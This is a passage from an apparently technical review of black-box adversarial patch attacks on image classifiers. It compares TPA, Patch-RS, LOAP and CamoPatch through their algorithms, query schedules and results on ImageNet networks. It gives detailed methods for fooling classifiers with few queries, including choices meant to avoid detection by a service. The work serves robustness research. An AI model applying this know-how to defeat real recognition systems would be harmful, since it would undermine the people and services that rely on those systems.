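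TPA can't change the pixels of a texture to suit the image or to exploit a weakness of the particular network. If the best available piece of texture raises the target class to 0.40 and the true class stays at 0.45, the attack can't refine the patch enough to close that gap, so it has to add another patch.

### One agent for each added patch

TPA trains its agents one after another, whereas the monochrome attack uses a single agent to place all three rectangles. The first TPA agent looks for the best place and texture for one patch. If the classifier still gives the right answer (or, in a targeted attack, anything but the target), the attack fixes that patch in the image and trains a second agent to place another on the patched image. This continues until the attack succeeds or reaches its patch limit. Because the size of each patch is fixed, the reward no longer needs an area penalty. An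 agent's training ends early if its reward stops improving.

Each agent makes only five choices, whereas one agent placing eight patches at once would make 40. But later agents can't move earlier patches, so the first patch goes where it works best by itself, even though a slightly worse place might have combined better with the second.

### Untargeted results

Yang and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet validation images on four networks: ResNet50, DenseNet121, ResNeXt50 and MobileNet-V2. They left out VGG because it had supplied the textures. Each attack could use up to 10,000 queries per image. ResNet50 classified 72.8% of the images correctly without an attack, and the table shows the attacks' results on this network.

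| Attack on ResNet50, untargeted | Accuracy under attack | Average area | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings, three grey rectangles | 0.40% | 18.05% | 10,000 |
| Monochrome, grey | 0.00% | 6.57% | 9,659 |
| Monochrome, coloured | 0.00% | 5.41% | 9,681 |
| TPA, up to four 4% patches | 0.30% | 5.06% | 1,137 |
| TPA, up to eight 2% patches | 0.30% | 3.10% | 983 |

Every attack in the table succeeded on more than 99% of the images that ResNet50 had classified correctly. Even plain grey rectangles, an attack from 2016, can do this if they are allowed to be large enough, so the success rate is of very little use for comparing the attacks here. They differ in how much of the image they cover and how many queries they need.

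TPA with 2% patches covered about a sixth as much area as the Hastings attack. On the other three networks, it covered 2.74% to 3.25% of the image and used 756 to 1,088 queries.

The tenfold saving in queries overstates TPA's advantage, because the attacks stop under different rules. The Hastings attack always draws 10,000 samples. The monochrome attack's reward penalizes area, so it probably keeps shrinking its rectangles long after the classifier first fails. TPA stops adding patches once the attack succeeds. The two older attacks may have first fooled the classifier much earlier than 10,000 queries, but we can't tell when from the query counts.

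The areas also need careful interpretation, because the paper doesn't report the value of σ, which controls how strongly the monochrome agent favors small rectangles.

### Targeted results: patch size against queries

For targeted attacks, Yang and colleagues allowed 50,000 queries and up to ten patches, and tried three patch sizes. The third column of the table is the average area divided by the size of one patch, which is the approximate number of patches per image if they don't overlap.

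| TPA on ResNet50, targeted | Average area | Patches per image | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% patches | 7.80% | 3.9 | 97.6% | 15,728 |
| 4% patches | 9.97% | 2.5 | 99.7% | 8,643 |
| 10% patches | 15.36% | 1.5 | 100.0% | 3,747 |

All three settings had far higher success rates than the coloured rectangles, which reached 25.9% at 18.45% area, and they covered less area. Success rates on the other networks were similar, at 97.1% to 98.5% for 2% patches and 100% on every network for 10% patches.

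Smaller patches tend to cover less of the image in total but require more queries. Each added patch needs a newly trained agent, so an attack with four patches requires four rounds of training. A patch covering 10% of the image adds much more of the target's texture at once and often succeeds alone, but it can cover more area than necessary. If an attack needs to cover 11% of an image, six 2% patches might be enough, covering 12%, while 10% patches would have to cover 20%. Going from 2% to 10% patches cut the queries by about three quarters and nearly doubled the area covered.

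The best setting depends on what limits the attacker. An attacker who pays per query, or who fears that a service will notice thousands of similar images, would choose large patches. One who needs the result to look like an ordinary photo with a small sticker would prefer small patches, although four stickers may be at least as conspicuous as one larger one.

### What several patches and average areas conceal

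In all of these results, the total patched area could vary. The untargeted attack reached 99.6% with up to eight patches, each covering 2% of the image. The targeted attack could use up to ten patches of 10% each, enough in principle to cover the whole image.

The averages give a rough idea of how often one patch is enough. In the untargeted attack on ResNet50, the average area of 3.10% corresponds to 1.55 patches per image, assuming that patches don't overlap and that every image in the average received at least one. If no image needed more than two patches, 55% needed a second. If the images that needed more than one all used eight, they made up only 8% of the total. One 2% patch was therefore enough for between 45% and 92% of images, which is well below the headline figure.

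A patch covering 2% of a 224 × 224 image measures about 32 × 32 pixels. Croce and colleagues later restricted the attack to a single patch of 20 × 20 pixels, and its success was much lower. The 2% patch has roughly two and a half times the area of theirs.

Mahmood and colleagues classify PatchAttack's reported success rate as one that counts any misclassification, with no limit on queries or on the size of the change. They are too strict about queries, since Yang and colleagues set limits of 10,000 and 50,000. They have a point about size, because TPA's cap on the number of patches is generous.

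### Do the textures carry over better than optimised patches?

For TPA to succeed, textures made with VGG19 must also work on other networks. To test whether ordinary adversarial patches would work just as well, Yang and colleagues built a second library with the white-box method of Brown and colleagues. They optimised one patch on VGG19 for each of the 1,000 classes, each covering 8.95% of the image (about 67 × 67 pixels), then used them against the other four networks.

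The patches reduced VGG19's accuracy to 0.20%, and in targeted attacks the network returned the chosen class for 98.2% of images. They were much less effective on other networks.

| Network | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy with a patch made on VGG19 | Target class returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 72.8% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.1% | 57.8% | 1.7% |
| ResNeXt50 | 76.2% | 65.3% | 0.1% |
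| MobileNet-V2 | 68.8% | 56.0% | 0.1% |

Accuracy fell by 10 to 16 points, perhaps partly because the patches covered 9% of the image. The targeted attacks failed almost completely. Yang and colleagues conclude that their own textures are the better design and that the white-box patches overfit to the network they were made on.

The first half of this conclusion is well supported. The second is plausible, but the test compares the two libraries unequally. TPA has 30 textures per class, can cut each in thousands of ways, can place several pieces, and uses thousands of queries to the attacked network to find a combination that works. The white-box library has one patch per class, and the paper doesn't describe any search on the attacked network to place it. A fairer test would give the same agent both libraries and the same number of queries. Some of the white-box patches might then do better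 than the table suggests, though their success rate is near zero and would have to rise a lot to match TPA's.

### How much the learning contributes

PatchAttack differs from the Hastings attack in using textures and in replacing the random walk with a learned policy. To measure the effect of each difference, Yang and colleagues also ran Hastings sampling on coloured rectangles and on the texture library. The results for ResNet50 are below. The textured attacks use up to four 4% patches when untargeted and up to ten when targeted.

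| Search and patches | Untargeted: accuracy | Area | Queries | Targeted: success | Area | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, coloured rectangles | 0.20% | 16.88% | 10,000 | 24.8% | 69.63% | 50,000 |
| Agent, coloured rectangles | 0.00% | 5.41% | 9,681 | 25.9% | 18.45% | 28,361 |
| Sampling, textures | 1.10% | 5.42% | 3,523 | 99.8% | 10.89% | 14,345 |
| Agent, textures | 0.30% | 5.06% | 1,137 | 99.7% | 9.97% | 8,643 |

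The textures account for almost all of the gain in targeted success. With rectangles, both searches succeed on about a quarter of the images, and with textures both succeed on nearly all of them. Sampling is ahead by 0.1 points, or one image in 1,000.

The agent's contribution depends on the type of patch. With rectangles, it finds much smaller patches, with about a third of the area in untargeted attacks and about a quarter in targeted ones. With textures, the patch size is fixed and the areas are nearly equal, so the agent mainly saves queries, needing about a third as many in untargeted attacks and 60% as many in targeted ones. This saving is useful but much smaller than the tenfold difference in the untargeted results above, where the attacks also differed in patches and stopping rules.

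Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two searches are comparable in accuracy and area once both can use the textures, and they credit the library for this, but they still present reinforcement learning as much more effective than random search. Their comparison supports only the narrower claim that a policy needs fewer queries than one particular random walk, the Metropolis algorithm, which accepts some worse candidates and uses queries on them. In their patch experiments, they did not test a random search that kept only improvements.

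## Patch-RS: random search over content and position

Patch-RS is a random search that keeps a change only if it improves the attack. Yang and colleagues left this kind of search out of their comparison. It does not train an agent, need a texture library or estimate gradients. Patch-RS is part of the Sparse-RS framework of Croce and colleagues, which also includes attacks that change scattered pixels or repaint a thin frame along the edge of the image.

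### How random search works

Random search minimises a function without using its gradient, and dates back to work by Rastrigin in 1963. Each step makes a random change to the current solution and keeps the change only if it lowers the loss.

Suppose a patch has its left edge at column 50 and the margin loss is 0.30. A proposal moves the patch to column 117, and the attacker uses one query to measure the loss there. If the loss is 0.25, the patch stays at column 117. If it is 0.35, the patch returns to column 50, and the query has been used without lowering the loss. This rule doesn't use gradients, so it works for discrete positions just as it does for colours.

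The best evidence that random search suits discrete choices comes from the scattered-pixel version of Sparse-RS, in which the attacker must pick a set of pixels out of 50,176. With 50 pixels on ResNet-50, it raised the robust test error to 95.8%, while the stronger of two white-box attacks reached 81.2%. The advantage should be smaller for patches, because a patch's position takes just two numbers and most of the search concerns its content, for which gradients work well. LOAP with full access to the gradients still beats Patch-RS.

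The weakness of random search is that each query shows only whether one candidate is better than the current solution. If every proposal were a completely new random patch, hardly any would be an improvement after the first few. Croce and colleagues therefore focused mainly on choosing which changes to propose. Their proposals always use the whole allowed area and extreme colour values, because they reasoned that larger changes should fool the classifier sooner. The proposed changes also become smaller as the search goes on, much as gradient methods reduce their step size.

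### Square Attack and SignHunter

With the position fixed, choosing a patch's content is like a pixel-level attack with a limit so loose that each value can be anything from 0 to 1. Croce and colleagues could therefore use existing pixel-level attacks in their framework, and they tried two score-based ones, Square Attack and SignHunter.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) applies random search to pixel-level attacks. It first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, which raise or lower each colour channel by the maximum permitted amount. Each step then picks a square at a random position and randomly chooses whether to raise or lower each colour channel across the whole square.

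Square Attack uses squares because of how convolutional networks process images. The first layer slides small filters across the image, for example with windows of 3 × 3 pixels, and a change can affect a filter most when it fills the whole window. A 6 × 6 square changes 36 pixels and fills 16 windows completely. With the same number of pixels, a 4 × 9 rectangle fills 14, a 3 × 12 strip fills 10, and scattered pixels usually fill none. In tests on ResNet-50, Square Attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares, 93 with rectangles of the same average area, and 339 with the same number of randomly chosen pixels. All three versions succeeded on every image, so failures don't distort these averages.

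*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) introduced SignHunter, which estimates only the signs of the gradient. LOAP's pixel update also uses only these signs. SignHunter starts from a guess and flips all the signs at once, then each half in turn, each quarter, and so on down to single values, keeping every flip that increases the classifier's loss. It has no settings to tune, but a full pass over the 1,200 values of a 20 × 20 patch takes 4,095 flips.

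### The Patch-RS algorithm

Patch-RS borrows the square updates from Square Attack and changes how the search starts and ends. For an untargeted attack, it runs as follows:

1. Start with a black patch and paint 1,000 squares of random size onto it at random positions, each in one of eight colours. Paste the patch into the image and query the classifier to get the loss.
2. Pick a random square inside the patch, fill it with one of the eight colours, and query the classifier. Keep the new content only if the loss is lower. Do this four times.
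3. Shift the patch by a random number of rows and columns, query the classifier, and keep the new position only if the loss is lower.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with smaller squares and shorter shifts. Late in the search, change only one colour channel of one pixel at a time.
5. Stop when the classifier returns a wrong class or the queries run out.

The eight colours are the corners of the RGB cube, where red, green and blue are each either 0 or 1: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, magenta and cyan. This restriction makes the search much smaller. At any one position, a 20 × 20 patch has 8⁴⁰⁰ possible contents, a number with 362 digits. With 256 levels per channel, the number would have 2,890 digits. Patch-RS can't produce intermediate shades, but this may not weaken the attack much. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful pixel-level attacks usually push almost every value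 to the limit.

Each Patch-RS query tests either new content or a new position, so an improvement that came from the pixels is never attributed to a shift, as it can be in LOAP. But Patch-RS also rejects positions that would be better only with different content. Unlike Fawzi and Frossard's random walk, it never accepts a worse candidate, so it relies on large early changes to escape a bad start.

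For targeted attacks, with a 40 × 40 patch and 50,000 queries, Patch-RS tests a new position only on every tenth query. Croce and colleagues reason that a larger patch has more content to optimise and fewer possible positions.

### The schedule for a 20 × 20 patch

Each content update uses a square with sides of √α × 20 pixels, where α is the share of the patch that the square covers. With a limit of 10,000 queries, α starts at 0.4 and halves after iterations 10, 50, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. The table rounds the side to the nearest whole pixel, as Square Attack does. Its last column gives the largest shift allowed in each direction at the start of the phase.

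| Iterations | α | √α × 20 | Side of square | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 0.4 | 12.65 | 13 | ±168 |
| 10–50 | 0.2 | 8.94 | 9 | ±168 |
| 50–200 | 0.1 | 6.32 | 6 | ±167 |
| 200–500 | 0.05 | 4.47 | 4 | ±165 |
| 500–1,000 | 0.025 | 3.16 | 3 | ±160 |
| 1,000–2,000 | 0.0125 | 2.24 | 2 | ±151 |
| 2,000–4,000 | 0.00625 | 1.58 | 2 | ±134 |
| 4,000–10,000 | 0.003 or less | 1.12 or less | 1 | ±101 |

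In the first ten iterations, each square update changes 169 of the patch's 400 pixels. After a tenth of the queries, each update changes only four. The last two halvings have no effect because the square is already one pixel.

(Croce and colleagues write that they inherited this schedule from Square Attack, but the *Square Attack* paper lists no halving at iteration 500. Without it, the single-pixel phase would start at iteration 6,000.)

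Single-channel updates take up the second half of the single-pixel phase, here from iteration 7,000 onward. Suppose a white pixel would work better in magenta, which only requires changing its green value from 1 to 0. A full-colour update of that pixel draws magenta one time in eight, while a single-channel update changes just one of the pixel's three values. The last 3,000 iterations include 2,400 content updates, an average of two for each of the patch's 1,200 values.

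The largest shift starts at three quarters of the image's side, which is 168 pixels, and shrinks in a straight line to 0:

h = 168 × (1 − i/10,000)

Here i is the iteration number. Halfway through the search, Patch-RS changes the content one pixel at a time but can still propose moving the patch by up to 84 pixels in each direction. Such long moves probably succeed very rarely by then, since LaVAN's finished patches stopped working when shifted by one pixel. About 1,200 of the 2,000 position updates come after iteration 4,000, so shrinking the window faster might save some queries.

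When a shift would carry the patch beyond the edge of the image, Patch-RS stops it at the edge. As a result, the early search samples the edges much more densely than the interior, where the object usually is. The paper doesn't discuss this side effect. From the centre of the image, about 64% of the first position proposals put the patch against at least one edge, although only 2% of all positions are there. From a corner, about a quarter of the early proposals leave the patch where it is.

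The targeted schedule uses the same sequence of square sizes, but each phase lasts five times as long to match the limit of 50,000 queries. α starts at 0.1, which again gives a side length of √0.1 × 40 ≈ 12.65 pixels.

### The two loss functions and class drift

In symbols, the margin loss that Patch-RS minimises in untargeted attacks is

L = f_y(x') − max_{r≠y} f_r(x')

The cross-entropy loss of the target class t, which it minimises in targeted attacks, is

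L = −f_t(x') + log Σ_r exp(f_r(x'))

The scores in the second formula are raw scores, before the classifier converts them to probabilities. The loss equals −log of the target's probability.

Targeted attacks could also use a margin loss, defined as the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried this in Square Attack and found it used queries less efficiently. They suspect that the highest-scoring other class keeps changing, so successive updates partly cancel out.

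For example, suppose the target is lionfish and the raw scores are cat 6, dog 4 and lionfish 3. A candidate changes them to cat 5.5, dog 5.4 and lionfish 3. The targeted margin falls from 3 to 2.5, so a search that minimizes the margin would accept the candidate, even though the lionfish score hasn't changed and dog now scores almost as high as cat. A search using cross-entropy loss would reject it, because the loss rises slightly, from 3.17 to 3.19.

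The margin loss is the better choice for untargeted attacks, at least in Square Attack, where Tariolle and Yger (2026) compared the two losses in *Opportunistic Target Selection*. Untargeted cross-entropy only lowers the true class's probability, regardless of which class gains. The attack may therefore move towards one wrong class and then switch to another, which Tariolle and Yger call class drift. They remedy this by running the untargeted attack briefly and then targeting the leading wrong class.

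They attacked ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet images, a limit of 15,000 iterations, and changes of at most 8 steps out of 255 per value.

| Square Attack on ResNet-50 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 85.0% |
| Cross-entropy loss, switching to the leading wrong class | 98.0% |
| Margin loss | 98.7% |
| Margin loss, switching to the leading wrong class | 98.7% |

The margin loss already compares the true class with the leading wrong class at every query, so switching adds nothing to it. In a run with 10,000 iterations, picking a random wrong class as the target lowered the success rate with cross-entropy from 81% to 53%. The timing of the switch made no measurable difference between 5 and 500 iterations.

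For Square Attack, the gain in success rate comes only from this one network, because the cross-entropy version already succeeded on every image with the other four standard networks. Tariolle and Yger also argue that the margin loss can't simply replace their method, because it needs raw scores. That argument is weak for attackers who see probabilities, because they can compute the margin too. The difference between the logarithms of two probabilities equals the difference between the raw scores.

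Tariolle and Yger tested small changes across the whole image, not patches, so any conclusion about Patch-RS is an inference. Untargeted Patch-RS uses the margin loss, which suggests that class drift does it little harm and that switching to a target would bring little or no gain. Drift may not be the main problem for the black-box adaptation of LOAP either. LOAP maximises cross-entropy, which might make it more susceptible to drift, but switching to a target didn't help Bandits, the only attack in the study that estimates gradients.

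### What each design choice contributes

Croce and colleagues tested parts of the design separately, using untargeted attacks on VGG and ResNet with a 20 × 20 patch and 10,000 queries. The figures are averages over five random seeds, with the standard deviation across seeds after the ±. The mean query counts include failed attacks.

The top row of the table is Square Attack's own content update inside the Sparse-RS framework, and the bottom row is Patch-RS.

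| Starting pattern | Single-channel updates | VGG: success | VGG: mean queries | ResNet: success | ResNet: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | No | 85.6% ± 1.1 | 2,367 | 78.5% ± 1.0 | 2,877 |
| Stripes | Yes | 85.7% ± 1.4 | 2,359 | 79.1% ± 1.1 | 2,861 |
| Squares | No | 87.1% ± 0.9 | 2,174 | 78.9% ± 1.3 | 2,820 |
| Squares | Yes | 87.8% ± 0.7 | 2,160 | 79.5% ± 1.4 | 2,808 |

Together, the two changes add 2.2 points on VGG, mostly from the starting pattern, which also lowers the median from 533 queries to 429. On ResNet they add 1.0 point, which chance could explain because it is about the size of the variation between seeds. The single-channel updates add at most 0.7 points. They can't affect the median because they begin after the attack has succeeded on more than half of the images.

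Most of the performance therefore comes from the framework and the square updates, which the top row already includes. SignHunter in the same framework reached 82.6% on VGG and 75.3% on ResNet, so replacing it with Square Attack's update gained 3.0 and 3.2 points, more than all the changes specific to Patch-RS did.

Squares are the preferred starting pattern only for patches. In Square Attack's original setting, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that stripes worked better, taking an average of 73 queries compared with 90 for random squares.

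Croce and colleagues also varied how often Patch-RS tries a new position.

| Position updates : content updates | VGG: success | VGG: median queries | ResNet: success | ResNet: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 : 1 | 76.8% | 779 | 72.0% | 731 |
| 4 : 1 | 82.4% | 485 | 75.3% | 443 |
| 1 : 1 | 86.8% | 352 | 79.6% | 316 |
| 1 : 4 | 87.8% | 429 | 79.5% | 438 |
| 1 : 9 | 87.5% | 542 | 78.4% | 533 |

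Spending nine tenths of the queries on position lowers the success rate by 11 points on VGG and 7.5 on ResNet compared with the standard 1:4 ratio. Success rates barely differ among the three lower rows, but strict alternation (1:1) has clearly the lowest medians. An attacker with only a few hundred queries would probably do better with that ratio. Trying many positions early and few later may also make sense, but Croce and colleagues did not test this.

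They report that Patch-RS, Square Attack and SignHunter rank in the same order at every ratio and that a bad ratio hurts Patch-RS less. Patch-RS does have the highest success rate in every row. But on VGG at 9 : 1, SignHunter overtakes Square Attack (74.9% against 71.4%), and its success rate drops less than that of Patch-RS when the ratio goes from 1 : 4 to 9 : 1.

The experiments don't measure how much Patch-RS gains from moving the patch, because every ratio tested includes some position updates. The evidence for a shrinking schedule comes from the scattered-pixel version of Sparse-RS, where constantly small changes still gave a high success rate but took more queries, and constantly large ones lowered the success rate. This pattern may well hold for patches too, but the paper doesn't test it.

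### What the theory covers

Croce and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected number of queries, but only for sparse pixel changes on a linear model, not for patches. In the proof, the input has d features that are either 0 or 1, and the attacker may change k of them. Each feature has a fixed effect on the score, which the attacker doesn't know. The attacker swaps one chosen feature for another at each step and keeps swaps that help. To end up with k features that are all among the m most useful ones, this search needs on average fewer than

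(d − k) · k · (ln k + 2)/(m − k)

queries. Measuring the effect of every feature separately would take about d queries. With d = 150,528 and k = 150, the bound falls below d once m exceeds about 1,200, so random search has a guaranteed advantage if the attacker can settle for features from the best 0.8%. If any of the best 10,000 will do, the bound is about 16,000 queries. That is still above the limit of 10,000 in the untargeted experiments.

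Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis doesn't transfer directly to neural networks. They point out that many networks behave like a linear model in a small enough neighbourhood of an image, but setting a patch's pixels to 0 or 1 usually moves the image far outside that neighbourhood. A patch attacker also can't swap pixels one by one, because a patch has to stay in one piece.

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that random search eventually reaches a point where the loss is flat. They assume that the loss is smooth, that pixel values have no limits, and that proposals on average make some progress in every direction. Squares of a single colour don't meet the last condition. If the loss falls only when neighbouring pixels change in opposite directions, as in a checkerboard, a 2 × 2 square of one colour has no effect to first order. The proof does cover squares in which each value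 changes independently, but in Square Attack those needed an average of 153 queries, compared with 73 for single-colour squares. The single-colour squares that Patch-RS uses for its first 4,000 iterations therefore have good experimental support, but the proof doesn't cover them.

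## The three methods compared under one protocol

Croce and colleagues ran all three attacks against VGG and ResNet on the same 500 ImageNet images. Every attack used a single square patch, and the patch size was the same for all three methods. Untargeted attacks used a 20 × 20 patch and up to 10,000 queries per image. Targeted attacks used a 40 × 40 patch, up to 50,000 queries per image and a random target class for each image.

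The comparison includes two versions of LOAP. White-box LOAP uses the network's exact gradients and is a reference for what is possible with full access. LOAP with gradient estimation is a black-box adaptation that Croce and colleagues wrote for this comparison.

| Untargeted, 20 × 20 patch | VGG: success | VGG: mean queries | VGG: median | ResNet: success | ResNet: mean queries | ResNet: median |
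|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOAP with gradient estimation | 55.1% | 5,879 | 7,230 | 40.6% | 6,870 | 10,000 |
| TPA | 46.1% | 6,085 | 8,080 | 49.0% | 5,722 | 5,280 |
| Patch-RS | 87.8% | 2,160 | 429 | 79.5% | 2,808 | 438 |
| White-box LOAP | 98.3% | – | – | 82.2% | – | – |

| Targeted, 40 × 40 patch | VGG: success | VGG: mean queries | VGG: median | ResNet: success | ResNet: mean queries | ResNet: median |
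|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOAP with gradient estimation | 23.9% | 44,134 | 50,000 | 18.4% | 45,370 | 50,000 |
| TPA | 5.1% | 29,934 | 34,000 | 6.0% | 31,690 | 34,667 |
| Patch-RS | 72.7% | 22,912 | 14,407 | 55.6% | 30,290 | 34,775 |
| White-box LOAP | 99.4% | – | – | 94.8% | – | – |

Patch-RS has the highest success rate and the lowest mean query count of the three black-box attacks in every setting. TPA does better than LOAP with gradient estimation in the untargeted test on ResNet, but worse in the untargeted test on VGG and in both targeted tests.

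(The untargeted rates probably cover fewer than 500 images. The SignHunter version of the attack, which gives the same result on every run, has a rate of 75.3% on ResNet, and that would be 376.5 images out of 500. The rates presumably leave out images that the network already got wrong.)

### What estimated gradients cost LOAP

LOAP with gradient estimation finds out which way to change the patch by adding random noise to it. It draws a random number for every value in the patch, which together form the noise s. It then submits one image with the noise added and one with the noise subtracted, and compares the two losses, l₁ and l₂:

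g ← g + (l₁ − l₂)/(2η) · s

Here g is the estimated gradient and η sets the strength of the noise. Suppose η is 0.29 and the loss is 1.30 with the noise added and 1.10 with it subtracted. The factor in front of s is then 0.20/0.58, or 0.34. The estimated slope rises by 0.52 for a value whose random number was +1.5 and falls by 0.14 for one whose number was −0.4.

Each step repeats this five times, which takes 10 queries, and uses one more query to try shifting the patch by five pixels in a random direction. At 11 queries per step, a limit of 10,000 allows 909 steps.

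White-box LOAP's success rate on ResNet is twice that of the black-box version. A shortage of steps can't explain the difference, because the white-box version ran for 1,000 steps. In the targeted test, the black-box version had 4,545 steps but succeeded on only 18.4% of the images, compared with 94.8% for the white-box version. Some of the difference may come from other settings, since the white-box version tries all four shifts at every step and changes each value by 0.05 instead of 0.02. But most of it must come from the quality of the gradients.

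Five random directions give very little information about 1,200 slopes. If the loss were linear and all the slopes equally steep, they would give the right sign for about 53% of the values, compared with 50% from guessing, and the remaining values would move the wrong way.

The adaptation makes up for some of this by starting each estimate from the previous one. After 100 steps, it has measured 500 directions, and about 74% of the signs would be right under the same assumptions. But the patch changes at every step, so the older measurements gradually become outdated.

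The noise is also strong. Croce and colleagues set η to 10/(20 × √3), or 0.29, for the small patch, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1. Many of the test images must therefore contain values outside the valid range, and the algorithm as printed doesn't clip them. An attacker submitting ordinary image files to a service couldn't send such values and would have to clip the noise, which would distort the estimate.

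Patch-RS uses every query to test a patch that might already succeed, whereas this version of LOAP uses 10 of every 11 for measurements. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, successful attacks on ResNet average roughly 950 queries for Patch-RS and 2,300 for LOAP. The real gap is probably wider, because LOAP likely succeeds mostly on the easier images.

### Why TPA falls from 99.6% to 49.0%

In its own paper, TPA reached 99.6% on ResNet50 with up to eight patches of 2% each, which covered 3.10% of the image on average. Croce and colleagues allowed it one patch covering 0.8%, about a quarter of that average and a twentieth of the 16% maximum. In their targeted test, they allowed it one patch covering 3.2%, while the original targeted attack could use up to ten patches and covered at least 7.8% on average.

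TPA suffers more from this restriction than the other attacks would, because it can't repaint its textures and relies on extra patches instead.

The early-stopping rule also lowers PatchAttack's success rate. With only one patch allowed, no new agent takes over when the first stops improving, so the attack ends. In the targeted test on ResNet, 94% of the attacks failed, and the mean over all attacks was 31,690 queries. The failed attacks therefore used at most 33,700 queries on average, leaving about a third of their limit unused. Restarting with the remaining queries might have raised the 6.0% success rate a little, but probably not close to 55.6%.

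TPA's median of 5,280 queries on ResNet is misleading for the same reason. The attack failed on more than half of the images, so the median is only the number of queries by which half of the attacks had ended, successfully or not.

TPA did slightly worse on VGG than on ResNet, even though its textures were made with VGG19, a close relative of the VGG network in this test. The attacks that optimise pixels all did better on VGG, by 8.3 points for Patch-RS, 14.5 for LOAP with gradient estimation and 16.1 for white-box LOAP. VGG seems to be an easy target for an attacker who can adjust the patch's content, which would explain why LOAP overtakes TPA there.

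### How close Patch-RS comes to exact gradients

In the untargeted test, Patch-RS is 2.7 points behind white-box LOAP on ResNet and 10.5 points behind on VGG. The ResNet gap is quite small, given that Patch-RS's success rate varies by 1.4 points (one standard deviation) between random seeds. But LOAP could score higher with restarts. Croce and colleagues mention none for LOAP, while its designers used 33 runs per image and found that restarts helped considerably.

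The difference is much larger for targeted attacks, at 26.7 points on VGG and 39.2 on ResNet. White-box LOAP did better in the targeted test than in the untargeted one because a patch with four times the area more than made up for the harder goal. The larger patch didn't make up for it with Patch-RS, even with five times as many queries.

A likely reason is that many different patches can make an untargeted attack succeed, while a targeted attack must set the patch's 4,800 values so that the classifier predicts one particular class. White-box LOAP uses the gradient for each value, but Patch-RS has to find good values by trial and error.

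More queries would improve Patch-RS's results only slowly. On ResNet, it reached half of the targets within about 34,800 queries, and the remaining 15,200 added 5.6 percentage points.

Patch-RS's lead over the other black-box attacks doesn't depend on its own refinements. When Croce and colleagues kept their random search for the patch's position but used SignHunter for its content, the attack still had a success rate of 63.6% on VGG and 48.6% on ResNet in the targeted test. With Square Attack for the content, the rates were 70.9% and 53.7%.

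Croce and colleagues were comparing their own attack, Patch-RS, with its competitors, so it matters how they set the competitors up. They tuned LOAP's adaptation for the highest final success rate. For TPA's untargeted attack, they asked its authors for the best settings. They chose the targeted settings themselves, based on the published code, so TPA's targeted results are less certain. They took a fair amount of care, but the comparison used a single small patch, which is the task Patch-RS was designed for. They didn't run a test in which every attack could place several patches.

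### CamoPatch: the same attacks run by another group

*CamoPatch* (Williams and Li, 2023) compared the black-box attacks again, as baselines for a new attack of the same name that makes patches blend into the image. Each patch consists of 100 semi-transparent circles. Seven numbers define each circle (two coordinates, a radius, three colour values and a transparency), so the attack searches over 700 numbers instead of the 4,800 values of a 40 × 40 patch. At each content update, it shifts these numbers by small random amounts and keeps the better version. Once the classifier is wrong, the attack looks for patches that also resemble the part of the image they cover.

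Every fifth query tries a new position. Unlike Patch-RS, CamoPatch sometimes accepts a worse position, with probability

exp(−d · k/300)

where d is the increase in the loss and k is the iteration number. This technique is called simulated annealing. If a move raises the loss by 0.1, the attack accepts it 90% of the time at iteration 300, 37% at iteration 3,000 and 4% at iteration 10,000.

Williams and Li gave every attack a 40 × 40 patch and 10,000 queries, and ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 images that each network classified correctly. The table shows success rates, converted from the accuracy they report after each attack.

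| Untargeted, 40 × 40 patch | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamoPatch | 90.3% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Patch-RS | 93.2% | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| TPA | 52.9% | 61.0% | 61.9% |
| LOAP with gradient estimation | 62.0% | 52.0% | 56.1% |

ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which splits the image into small squares and relates them to one another instead of sliding filters across it. Patch-RS does much better than TPA and LOAP on all three networks. LOAP again beats TPA on VGG and loses to it on ResNet, so that pattern in the first comparison wasn't due to chance.

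Under this protocol, TPA used a single patch covering 3.2% of the image and succeeded on only 61.0% of the images on ResNet-50. In its own paper, it had reached 99.6% with a slightly smaller average area of 3.10%, but it could add extra patches on difficult images. Those extra patches seem to explain more of its original success than the average area does.

Williams and Li's version of LOAP takes 50 noise measurements per step, compared with five in the version by Croce and colleagues. If each measurement takes two queries, as it does in the latter, the query limit allows fewer than 100 steps. The extra measurements improve the poor gradient estimates but leave far fewer steps, and both versions perform far worse than Patch-RS.

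Williams and Li also included the grey-rectangle attack of Fawzi and Frossard, which Croce and colleagues had left out because TPA had already beaten it in the PatchAttack paper. Here the older attack did better than TPA on all three networks, with success rates of 67.8%, 72.1% and 66.9%. That could mean that TPA's advantage disappears when it can't add patches. But Williams and Li don't explain how they limited the area of the rectangles, and the attack can fool almost any classifier if the rectangles are allowed to grow.

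CamoPatch's patches were much less conspicuous than those of Patch-RS. On ResNet-50, their average distance from the covered part of the image was 0.08, compared with 0.67 for Patch-RS. Simulated annealing made almost no difference to CamoPatch's success rate on the two standard networks where Williams and Li tested it (90.3% with it and 90.0% without on VGG-16, and 90.0% either way on ResNet-50). Refusing worse positions therefore probably does little to lower Patch-RS's success rate on ordinary networks.

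### IMPACT and STROKE: dropping the square

Two newer attacks do not restrict the patch to a fixed square. Yang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACT*, argue that earlier attacks are weaker because they optimise shape, position, number and content separately. Their attack searches for all four together in two phases. The first uses differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates and creates new ones from the differences between existing ones. The second keeps the shapes and refines their content. A further procedure merges scattered regions into connected, irregular patches.

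The attack in *STROKE* is much simpler. It places thin, filled rectangles at random positions and angles, each in one random colour. For untargeted attacks, the strokes are 24 pixels long and one or two pixels wide. The search has two phases:

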